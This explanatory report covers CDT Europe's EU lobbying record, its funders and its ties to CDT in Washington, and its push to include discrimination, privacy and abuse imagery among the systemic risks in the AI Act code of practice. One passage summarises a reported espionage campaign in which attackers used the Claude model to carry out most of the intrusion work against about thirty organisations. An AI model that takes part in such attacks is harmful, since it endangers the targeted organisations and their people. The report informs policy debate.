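# CDT Europe: its EU lobbying record and its work on the AI Act

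## What is CDT Europe, and what must it disclose as a lobby group?

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe) is a non-profit organisation in Brussels that lobbies the institutions of the European Union on technology law. Its stated aim is to promote and protect democracy and human rights in that law. It is the European affiliate of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology-policy group that has worked in Washington since 1994. CDT Europe lobbies on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Like the companies and trade associations that lobby on the Act, it has an entry in the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of lobby groups, but it must disclose different financial information there.

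### The organisation

CDT Europe was established on 26 February 2019, according to ECOOM's *Center for Democracy and Technology*, an entry in a Flemish registry of organisations. CDT Europe's *Europe Office* page gives 2020 as its first full year of operation. The group is legally a Belgian international non-profit with its own board, and an independent firm audits its accounts each year. It does not accept donations from private companies.

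CDT Europe and CDT in Washington are formally separate but overlap a good deal in practice. CDT (2021) announced that the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt and the human rights lawyer Morten Kjaerum were joining both CDT Europe's board and CDT's Global Board. The other three members of CDT Europe's board at the time were Peter Hustinx, a former European Data Protection Supervisor; Alan Davidson, then an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation; and Alexandra Reeve Givens, CDT's president and chief executive in Washington. CDT Europe calls itself part of "CDT Global", with offices in Brussels and Washington, and CDT lists Brussels posts among its own staff.

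Iverna McGowan led the Brussels office in 2021. The current director and secretary general is Asha Allen, who was previously deputy director and ran the programme on online expression, according to *Asha Allen*, a profile by the press-freedom alliance Media Freedom Rapid Response (MFRR). Sophie in 't Veld, who sat in the European Parliament for 20 years, chairs the advisory council, according to *Sophie in 't Veld*, a speaker profile from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

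CDT Europe divides its work into three programmes. Online Expression & Civic Space covers how online platforms moderate content and respond to hate speech and gender-based violence. Security, Surveillance & Human Rights opposes unwarranted government surveillance and defends strong encryption. The AI Act falls mainly under Equity & Data, which advocates assessing and documenting human rights risks when organisations develop or use AI, and providing explanations and remedies to people affected by automated decisions.

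### Arguing from fundamental rights

In EU law, "fundamental rights" refers to the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since December 2009. They include private life, the protection of personal data, freedom of expression and assembly, non-discrimination, and an effective remedy before a court. Lawmakers may limit most of these rights, but only by law, only as far as necessary for a legitimate aim, and without destroying their core. The Charter binds the EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. It applies to private companies mostly through legislation, which is one reason a rights group would care about the exact wording of a law on AI.

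Someone who argues from the Charter starts with the person on whom a system is used. Suppose an employer buys software to rank job applications, trained on ten years of the firm's own hiring, in which people with unbroken careers did best. It may rank women who took parental leave lower, though nobody told it to, and the applicant sees only a refusal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also uses hiring to illustrate that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, and so can hardly tell whether it disadvantaged them unfairly. To protect the applicant's right to non-discrimination, a rights group would want tests for bias before the software goes into use, and afterwards an explanation and a way to complain. It would still weigh the employer's costs against that right.

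Police cameras that compare every passer-by with a watchlist raise a different problem, which better accuracy would not solve. Even a system that made no errors would scan thousands of people whom nobody suspects, and some of them might stay away from a demonstration for that reason. The same reasoning that leads to safeguards for hiring software can lead to a ban on these cameras.

Industry and rights groups can both quote the first article of the AI Act to support their arguments. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act aims to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and Charter rights, and supporting innovation. Pavlidis, a law scholar in Cyprus, argues that fundamental rights serve in the Act as legal thresholds and triggers for procedures, not merely as aspirations.

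### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and hardly affects most of them because they pose so little. In the highest risk category, it bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and live identification of people in public places by police. Police may still use live identification in some cases, such as the search for an abducted person. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026.

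The Act permits high-risk systems, the tier below banned ones, if their providers and users meet extra duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses. The list includes CV-sorting software and systems that identify people remotely from their faces, where the Act does not ban them outright. The job applicant in the example above must wait for this protection, however. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

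The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. Every provider must document certain information about its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also address "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples that include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

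Three kinds of body enforce all this:

- The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also covers AI systems whose provider built the underlying model itself, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.
- National market surveillance authorities supervise other AI systems. They can demand documentation, data sets and source code, and can impose penalties. Anyone who has grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to them, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page explains.
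- The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that the EU's own institutions use.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Member states have been slower. They had until August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact, but by March 2026 the Commission had listed only eight of the 27 contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

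CDT Europe and industry have also both been occupied with two other texts. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Digital Omnibus is the Commission's package of 19 November 2025 to amend EU digital laws. One part, the data omnibus, covers data, privacy and cybersecurity. The other, the AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

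### How the Transparency Register works

The Parliament and the Commission created the register in 2011, and the Council joined under a 2021 agreement. *Lobbying in the EU* (2025), a legal review by scholars at the University of Barcelona, reports over 12,800 registered organisations and cites an estimate of nearly 30,000 lobbyists in Brussels.

Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, registration is voluntary, but the institutions grant certain kinds of access only to those who register. The review's statement that registration has been mandatory since 2021 is therefore true only indirectly, since an organisation that only writes open letters could stay out of the register. Commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists. The European Commission's *Transparency register* page, citing decisions of December 2024, describes a wider rule, under which all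 staff with management functions must publish information and minutes on their meetings with lobbyists, and those lobbyists must be registered if the subject is EU law or policy. In the Parliament, registration is required for a long-term access pass, for speaking at a committee's public hearing and for taking part in the work of intergroups, which are informal groupings of members.

Meetings, replies to consultations, campaigns, position papers and draft amendments count as lobbying under the register if their purpose is to influence EU law, policy or decisions. One of the exemptions, which matters for expert groups of any kind, covers facts, data or expertise that an official directly asked for. Organisations need not list these contacts.

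To register, an organisation fills in an online form with 15 headings. It states its goals, the EU laws it targets, its memberships, its finances and how many people lobby for it. The register counts these people in full-time equivalents, so three employees who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours of a 40-hour week on lobbying count as 1.75. An organisation with branches in several countries should register once for all of them, and it must also disclose connected bodies that its entry does not cover. CDT Europe's entry should therefore show its link with CDT in Washington, whether or not the entry covers both.

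Registrants declare all of this themselves and are responsible for its accuracy. A secretariat run by the three institutions screens each application and can query figures later. Registrants must update their entry every year. If they don't, the secretariat suspends it, then removes it after another 15 working days.

The institutions supply some information themselves, and a registrant cannot leave it out. The Commission's systems add meetings with commissioners, private offices and directors-general, as well as seats on expert groups and contributions to consultations that the registrant agreed to make public. The entry also links to meetings that members of the Parliament have published. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes register data, also shows who has held a Parliament access pass and for how long. But LobbyFacts warned in an April 2024 profile that its meeting lists covered only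 the top of the Commission, because the Commission did not volunteer information about meetings with lower-ranking staff. The decisions of December 2024 extended disclosure to managers, but not to staff below them.

Anyone may complain that a registrant has broken the register's code of conduct. If the complaint is admissible, the secretariat can investigate, and if it finds a breach, it can remove the organisation from the register. For a lobby group, the main penalty is the resulting loss of access. In serious cases the secretariat can also publish its decision and bar the organisation from registering again for between 20 working days and two years. The organisation can ask the register's management board for a review, and then go to the EU's Court of Justice or the European Ombudsman.

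### Lobbying costs and total budgets

The financial figures an organisation declares depend on whose interests it represents. Companies, and associations acting for them, estimate their yearly cost of lobbying the EU and declare the range it falls in. The estimate includes salaries, a share of office costs, campaigns, consultants' fees and part of any membership fees. Consultancies and law firms that lobby for clients declare their revenue from each client.

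An organisation that represents no commercial interest does not declare its lobbying costs, an exemption that LobbyFacts dates to 20 September 2021. It declares its exact total budget for the last closed financial year and its main types of funding. It must also name each contributor whose money exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of the total budget, and state the sum. An organisation with a budget of €100,000 must therefore name a donor who gave €15,000, but one with a budget of €1 million need not. An organisation with eleven equal funders would not have to name any of them, because each would provide about 9% of its budget.

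Whether an organisation may use this option depends on the interests it represents, not its legal form. A trade association is often legally a non-profit, but if most of its members are businesses, it represents commercial interests and must declare its lobbying costs. CDT Europe counts as non-commercial, so it may use the option.

The two main figures measure different things and can be far apart. In an invented example, a rights group spends a quarter of its money on lobbying the EU and the rest on research, training and court cases, while a software company has a mid-sized Brussels office.

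| | Rights group | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly spending | €1,000,000 | €2,000,000,000 |
| Spending on EU lobbying | €250,000 | €950,000 |
| Figure in the register | €1,000,000 | €900,000–€999,999 |

The company spends nearly four times as much on lobbying as the rights group, although the bottom row alone suggests that the rights group spends slightly more. This error always makes industry's lobbying look smaller by comparison, because a group's total budget cannot be less than what it spends on lobbying.

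The same gap appears in the real entry for the European Foundation for Democracy, a Brussels policy institute. The institute declared a total budget of €372,337 for 2021, and its LobbyFacts profile showed the equivalent of three quarters of one full-time lobbyist. The profile lists its lobbying costs as "None declared", which a reader could mistake for zero.

Adding up the lobbying costs declared by many companies and trade associations gives too high a total, because some money is counted twice. If a company pays €100,000 to a trade association that spends 60% of its time on lobbying, the company declares €60,000 of the fee as its own lobbying cost. The association then declares the same money when it spends it. The register's rules allow this double counting to avoid understating spending.

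Headcount is a fairer basis for comparison because every registrant must declare its lobbyists in full-time equivalents by the same method. It is still a good-faith estimate, and it can understate a company's lobbying effort. When a company hires a consultancy, it includes the fee in its declared costs, but the consultants may be counted only in the consultancy's entry.

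## What do the records show about CDT Europe's money and meetings?

The records contain much more about CDT in Washington than about CDT Europe. They show the American group's income, its largest donors and how much of its money comes from companies. For CDT Europe, they list five funders from 2022 and the size of one grant, but no total budget. The records of its meetings are also incomplete, and a search under its register number would miss at least two of its contacts with members of the European Parliament.

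### The register entry

CDT Europe's Transparency Register number is 57305017757-64, according to a July 2024 copy of its website. The only other established detail of its entry is the group's non-commercial status. Other documents provide a little of the missing information.

| Field | What is known |
|---|---|
| Interests represented | Non-commercial |
| Total budget | Not established |
| Funders and amounts | Five funders named on its website for 2022; one grant of €30,000 |
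| Lobbying staff, in full-time equivalents | Not established |
| Parliament access passes | Not established |
| EU laws followed | Not established from the entry; other documents show at least six |
| Commission meetings | Not established |

CDT Europe may have filled in the fields marked "unknown" in the table, since budget and headcount are both compulsory. In 2024, its website also linked to its audited accounts for 2022.

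LobbyFacts' *Stichting Open Future*, a copy of another digital-policy non-profit's entry, shows what a reader can learn from these fields. Open Future declared a total budget of €422,973 for 2022 and named three contributors: the Arcadia Fund with €300,000, Open Society Foundations with €53,363 and the Open Library of Richmond with €40,000. Together they account for 93% of the budget. Open Future did not have to name the Open Library of Richmond, which gave slightly less than 10% of the budget.

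CDT Europe lobbies on several subjects besides AI. CDT's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes its work on the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), a proposal on child sexual abuse material, a directive on gender-based violence and rules for political advertising. By January 2026 its website also featured a report on the EU's export controls for spyware. The lobbyists it declares therefore spend only some of their time on AI. CDT had almost 50 staff worldwide at the end of 2023, but the annual report gives no separate figure for Brussels.

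### CDT Europe's own funders

CDT Europe thanked five funders for their support in 2022:

- Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network that George Soros founded
- Civitates, which makes grants to support European democracy
- the European AI & Society Fund
- Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder
- the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company behind the Firefox browser

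The only known sum is a €30,000 grant from the European AI & Society Fund. It might not appear in the register, because CDT Europe has to name only contributions of more than 10% of its total budget for the year. The grant would exceed that share only if the budget was below €300,000.

CDT Europe said on the same web page that it accepted no donations from private companies, and the statement was still there in July 2024. By January 2026 CDT Europe had a new version of the page, without the funding section, the list of funders or the statement about companies. A redesign could explain this as easily as a change of policy, so it is unclear whether the group still refuses company money. The policy was based on the donor's legal form, so the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that owns a technology company, could still give money.

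### The finances of CDT in Washington

CDT in Washington does take money from companies, and it publishes how much. The 2024 figures below come from its *Financials* web page, last updated in July 2025, and the 2023 figures come from its annual report.

| Source of income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | $4,756,006 | $5,832,748 |
| Corporations | $2,670,723 | $2,547,215 |
| Events | $1,115,300 | $1,071,597 |
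| Court settlements and other | $286,966 | $780,828 |
| Individuals | $230,385 | $303,533 |
| Total | $9,059,381 | $10,535,921 |

The corporate share fell from 29% to 24%, mostly because other income grew. Companies gave only about $124,000 less than the year before.

Companies' real share may be higher because CDT counts event income separately. Its main event is the annual Tech Prom, and CDT's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended December 31, 2021* (2022) explain that sponsors receive tickets according to how much they pay. If companies supplied all the event income in 2024, their total share was about 34%.

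CDT reports its donations in bands, without exact sums. Five donors were in the top band for 2024, $500,000 or more: Google, Meta, the Ford Foundation, the Knight Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan founded. Google and Meta therefore gave at least $1 million between them, more than 9% of CDT's income. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. CDT Europe lobbies on the rules for general-purpose AI models, which several of these companies provide.

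These percentages are approximate because they are based on unaudited figures. ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology*, a database page built from the group's US tax returns, shows revenue of $11.3 million for 2024 and $7.8 million for 2023. The 2023 figure is $1.2 million lower than the annual report's.

### Does money pass from Washington to Brussels?

CDT in Washington has paid for work on the EU. Its audited accounts include a programme called "EU Office", which cost $122,741 in 2020 and $345,665 in 2021, when CDT Europe was already operating as a separate organisation. Of the 2021 total, $55,935 went to salaries and $246,532 to professional services, which usually means outside contractors. CDT also rented office space in Brussels from month to month.

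The accounts do not identify the contractors. If CDT Europe was one of them, a large part of the programme's cost may have been a payment from CDT in Washington to its Brussels affiliate. If they were consultants or lawyers, CDT bought EU work without passing money through CDT Europe. The notes to the accounts mention no transfer to CDT Europe.

It is also unclear whose donations paid for the EU Office. The accounts list free expression, internet architecture, privacy and data, and security and surveillance as the subjects on which CDT spent earmarked gifts in 2021. The EU Office is not on the list, so its money probably came from funds that were not earmarked, which can mix company and foundation donations.

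Foundation money for European work can also go through Washington. In June 2024 the Ford Foundation approved a $4.6 million grant to CDT in Washington for the four years to January 2028, and listed both the United States and Europe as benefiting. The grant record gives no figure for the European share. So even if a transfer from Washington to CDT Europe were proven, the money would not necessarily have come from companies.

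The annual report of CDT in Washington presents the two organisations' work as one but appears to leave out CDT Europe's income. It includes a chapter on CDT Europe's achievements and dates the work in Brussels to 2013, six years before the Belgian organisation existed. The financial pages are headed "U.S. Revenue and Support", which suggests that any income of the Belgian organisation is counted elsewhere.

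There is good evidence that CDT in Washington financed EU work in 2020 and 2021, but none that settles whether it paid CDT Europe. No comparable evidence is available for later years. CDT Europe's register entry could show whether CDT in Washington paid it, because CDT Europe would have to list the payment's source there if the contribution were large enough. Such a payment would not breach the wording of CDT Europe's policy on company donations, because CDT in Washington is a non-profit.

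### The argument about company donors

Critics have focused more on the American group than on the European one. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Amazon, Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok among CDT's largest donors, and company officials among the members of its board and advisory council. The *lobby network of the top 20 companies*, a list from the German transparency group LobbyControl, includes the Center for Democracy & Technology. It also includes research institutes such as Bruegel and the Centre for European Policy Studies, so a place on the list indicates a link with large companies but not necessarily lobbying on their behalf.

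CDT replies that its financial supporters have "no influence or control" over its projects or priorities, including its research. CDT Europe's website made the same promise in 2024. This answers the charge that donors give instructions, but it does less to address the worry that a group may, without being asked, go easy on a company whose money it expects to need next year.

CDT Europe has publicly sided against one of these donors. In September 2025, its *Statement in support for Bits of Freedom* (2025) backed a Dutch digital-rights group in its dispute with Meta over the Digital Services Act. Meta had given CDT in Washington at least $500,000 the year before. The statement is evidence of independence, but it is a single case and doesn't show which subjects, if any, CDT Europe has chosen to avoid.

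Other rights groups accept some company money but limit it. EDRi, the European Digital Rights network, caps corporate donations at 30% of its yearly budget in total and each one at 7.5% of the previous year's income. Excluding event income, CDT in Washington would have met the 30% limit in both 2023 and 2024. The limit for a single donor would have been about $680,000 in 2024. It is unclear whether Google and Meta stayed below it, because CDT's top donation band has no upper end. CDT Europe refused all company donations, which was stricter than either of EDRi's limits.

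### What industry spends

Digital companies and trade associations spent €151 million lobbying the EU in 2025, a third more than the €113 million they spent in 2023, according to two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Spending has also risen in other industries. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) puts spending by the biggest corporate lobbies across all sectors at €343 million a year or more, up €41 million from a year earlier. Meta, a large donor to CDT in Washington, is among the top spenders on EU lobbying in LobbyControl's league table (2026).

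These totals depend on what companies declare. Corporate Europe Observatory suspects that several declare too little, while double counting of membership fees pushes the total up. The groups that compile the totals also campaign against corporate lobbying, and they jointly run LobbyFacts, which warns that its data repeats any mistakes in the official data.

CDT Europe does not have to declare its lobbying costs, and without them it cannot be compared fairly with commercial lobbyists. Transparency International EU calls side-by-side comparisons of commercial and non-commercial budgets "factually misleading" in *Lobbyists*, its online database of register entries, and wants the same reporting rules for everyone. The difference in scale is still clear, because the entire 2024 income of CDT in Washington, which has to cover all its American work, was less than a tenth of what the digital sector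 spends on lobbying the EU. However, this compares one organisation with a whole industry, and CDT Europe is not the only rights group in Brussels.

Business also gets most of the recorded meetings at the top of the Commission. In 2025 companies accounted for 40% of meetings with commissioners' private offices and business groups for another 29%, according to figures from the news service Table.Media cited by LobbyControl. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear*, a May 2026 analysis, found that non-governmental organisations attended 16% of Commission meetings. The two counts cover different sets of meetings, but business is well ahead in both.

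### What the meeting records miss

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission published the meetings of only about 400 top officials until January 2025, when it extended the requirement to around 1,500. EU lawmakers agreed the AI Act in December 2023, before this change, so any meeting CDT Europe or a company had with a middle manager at the Commission during those negotiations probably left no public record.

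In the Parliament, disclosure depends on how each member fills in the record. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who jointly led the Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus as co-rapporteur, had declared 187 meetings by June 2026. He held about 19 of them as AI Omnibus rapporteur, including only one with a digital-rights group. None of those entries lists CDT Europe.

McNamara's list of meetings on the AI Omnibus omits his speech at CDT Europe's roundtable in September 2025, so someone who relied on the list alone would conclude that the two had no contact. There is no sign that he broke a rule by leaving it out. The Commission did not propose the law until two months after the roundtable, and a speech at an event is different from a scheduled meeting with a lobbyist. The list also leaves out written lobbying, such as a position paper or draft amendment emailed to a rapporteur's office.

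Only one of the 19 is a digital-rights group, which is suggestive but does not prove that industry had all the other meetings. The count also does not measure influence, because a 15-minute call and a two-hour negotiation each count as one meeting.

Hannah Neumann, a German Green MEP, recorded a meeting with CDT in March 2026. Her entry has no link to the register, so a search by CDT Europe's registration number would miss it. Without a link, a database also can't reliably distinguish a meeting with CDT Europe from one with CDT in Washington.

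Only slightly more than half of the Parliament's members log meetings in a way that researchers can match to the register, according to Transparency International EU. The group says members may log meetings with it under its official name, as "Transparency EU" or as "TI Europe". CDT Europe is at least as easy to mislabel, because it spells its name with "Centre", its American affiliate uses "Center", and both have the same initials.

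Register entries also do not list meetings with national government officials. On 11 October 2023, two months before the final deal on the AI Act, CDT Europe held a roundtable where civil society groups met the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, and senior representatives of 15 member states. Few lobbyists meet so many governments at once. CDT nevertheless wrote afterwards that civil society as a whole had struggled to get regulators to hear its concerns about the Act.

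## What did CDT Europe want from the code of practice, and what did it get?

CDT Europe wanted the code of practice to make providers of the most capable AI models assess those models for discrimination, invasions of privacy and the ability to produce sexual abuse images. Under the final code, providers must consider all of these risks but need to fully assess only those they judge to be systemic. They must always fully assess four other risks, including cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons.

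### How experts drafted the code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code, and about 1,000 participants could comment on their work, as Euronews reported. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

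The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That was more than two months after the AI Act's deadline.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera, who leads CDT Europe's Equity & Data programme, took part in the working groups. The experts received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Other participants may therefore have been responsible for changes that CDT Europe wanted.

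### CDT Europe's requests in 2024

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks that every signatory had to assess: cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Privacy was only among the further risks that signatories "may" identify.

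In a submission on this draft in late 2024, CDT Europe argued that the experts had put speculative dangers ahead of harms that models were already causing. It asked for four changes to the list:

- Broaden the entry on discrimination by dropping the words "large-scale" and "illegal". The first could lead providers to neglect small minorities, and the second would leave out disadvantages that EU equality law does not clearly cover, such as those based on social class.
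- Add child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent.
- Add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance, because models can memorise personal data from their training material and reproduce it.
- Rank the risks by the strength of the evidence, or make clear that their order has no meaning.

CDT Europe asked for heavier duties only in some areas. It wanted the experts to confirm that open-source developers need not restrict how people use their models, and it warned that vague duties on disinformation could lead providers to censor lawful speech. It also wanted providers to give the firms that build products on their models more information, including test results and methods for detecting bias.

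### From compulsory to optional and partly back

| Version | Discrimination | Privacy | Sexual abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Must consider | Must consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | Must consider | Must consider | Must consider |

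The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came closest to what CDT Europe wanted. Discrimination stayed on the compulsory list, though the entry still contained both words CDT Europe disliked. Signatories also had to consider privacy and sexual abuse images when they looked for additional risks.

The third draft reversed this. The experts moved discrimination to an optional list and kept only four risks compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025) pointed out that the change also meant providers had to define an unacceptable level of risk only for those four, and outside assessors did not have to look for risks that a provider had wrongly left out.

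CDT Europe then joined other groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation, in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In the letter, reproduced in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the groups said they suspected the experts were weakening the code to attract more signatures. They also argued that companies' existing safety frameworks were not an adequate model, because all but one of those the experts cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights.

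Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) made the case to a wider public in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Laura Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser, and David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. The three used the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. If the EU classed its R1 model as posing systemic risk, they argued, DeepSeek could sign the code and still do nothing about the model's biases.

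Seven MEPs who had helped negotiate the Act agreed, complaining to Virkkunen that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that MEPs also urged her to reject the code if necessary.

### What counts as a systemic risk?

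The dispute turned on a definition. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.
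3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it.

Under the narrow reading behind the third draft, the first condition limits the list to dangers that come from what the most advanced models can do. Discrimination would usually not meet this condition, because weaker models discriminate too.

CDT replied that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of these risks. According to the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A biased model that thousands of firms use could therefore pose a systemic risk even if its bias is not new. CDT also argued that discrimination can pass the narrow test. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could also be more prejudiced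 against its speakers.

The text of the Act does not fully support either side. Article 3(65) mentions reach only as a reason why an impact might be significant, so reach cannot replace the first condition. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot remove part of it. Both points count against CDT's broadest claim. But Recital 110 would make little sense if bias and privacy could never qualify. When they qualify, Article 55 requires the provider to assess them, so the third draft was wrong to call them optional. The most convincing reading is that providers must examine these risks case by case.

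### Can the model's developer see the harm?

The other argument for the third draft was that a company may not know that a recruiter uses its model to sort CVs, what instructions the recruiter gives it or which applicants lose out. The experts wrote in the draft that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws were better suited to addressing the optional risks.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, took this reasoning further. It argued that the list of risks should include only those a provider can assess in the model itself, and should drop harmful manipulation because that depends heavily on how a product uses the model. The paper may be Microsoft's. Its filing number suggests a date of 8 April 2025, and Microsoft's German subsidiary changed its own entry that day, according to the register's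 *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

CDT found gaps in the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems fall on the company that makes the hiring tool, and that company often cannot change the underlying model. The third draft did not even require the model's provider to tell that company how it had checked its training data for bias.

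The practical argument is stronger for fixing a bias than for finding one. Without knowing who its customers are, a developer can give its model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or in a career break, and compare the scores. CDT Europe had cited a similar audit of race and gender bias in GPT's hiring decisions. The experts themselves had accepted in the second draft that a provider might be able to assess some risks but not reduce them. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from the use of a model, so a risk can fall within the provider's duties even if it arises downstream.

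### One biased model under three versions of the code

Suppose a model classed as posing systemic risk scores CVs lower if they show a gap for parental leave, and many recruitment firms build their software on that model.

Under the first draft, the provider would have had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk from the start. It would have tested the model, worked out how its bias could harm applicants, and set severity levels, including one it considered intolerable without safeguards. It could still have argued that the bias was not large-scale or not illegal.

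Under the third draft, the provider had to consider discrimination if the risk was reasonably foreseeable, but had to select it for further work only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The provider could therefore have stopped much earlier, by noting that older models also penalise career breaks.

The final code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), puts the provider somewhere in between. It must take these steps:

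1. Draw up a list of possible systemic risks. Non-discrimination is one of the examples that the provider must draw on.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk. "Discriminatory bias" is one of the listed sources.
3. Decide which risks are systemic, using the three conditions from the Act's definition.

If the provider decides that the bias is systemic, it must do nearly everything required for a cyber risk. It must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and set criteria for what is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider may not put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk. If the provider decides that the bias is not systemic, its work on the bias under this chapter ends at the third step.

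So providers must consider risks such as discrimination, but what they conclude depends mainly on their own judgement. This is more than the third draft required, since a provider that never considered discrimination would now break its commitments. Providers must also report their process to the AI Office, which can question their reasoning. But the final code largely kept the narrow reading of systemic risk. A risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and whether it grows with a model's reach is only a contributing factor. When the final code came out, the experts responsible for the chapter urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

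None of the versions gives the rejected applicant an explanation or a way to complain. She depends on other rules for both, and the AI Act's duties on hiring software do not apply until December 2027.

CDT Europe did better on free expression. The experts removed disinformation and loss of trust in the media from the description of manipulation, and the final code includes freedom of expression among the rights that providers must consider.

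### Were the other risks "theoretical"?

In its 2024 submission, CDT Europe complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". On cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it said there was little clear evidence that current or imminent models added much danger to what existing technology already made possible. It considered the other two risks it named, loss of control and loss of trust in the media through disinformation, too vaguely defined to assess well.

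Later events have weakened the claim about cyber-attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People still chose the targets and made the key decisions, Claude sometimes invented login details that did not work, and the attackers got in only in a small number of cases. Even so, a provider that had ignored cyber offence for lack of evidence in 2024 would have been badly prepared a year later.

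The campaign came later, so it does not prove that CDT Europe misread the evidence in 2024. CDT Europe's mistake was to apply that evidence to a code that the experts also meant for future models. The campaign has no direct bearing on biological weapons or loss of control, and it does not weaken the case for testing models for discrimination. CDT Europe presented the two kinds of risk as competing for limited resources. That may be true for a small open-source project, but limited resources are a weak reason for a company the size of Google to leave either one out.

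### What providers asked for and how they were heard

Providers mostly wanted fewer and looser duties. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). Twelve digital-industry associations said the third draft was an improvement but still too heavy on reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* (2025). But Hugging Face, which hosts open models, criticised the third draft in its comments, *EU AI Act* (2025), partly for reducing transparency.

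The unsigned paper in the German register contains more specific requests, and the final code shows mixed results for them:

| Request | Final code |
|---|---|
| Make outside assessment optional | Required, with exceptions, for example for models similar to ones already judged safe |
| Take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list | Still compulsory |
| Drop detailed qualifications for staff who test models | A PhD is one of three suggested qualifications; three years' relevant work is another |

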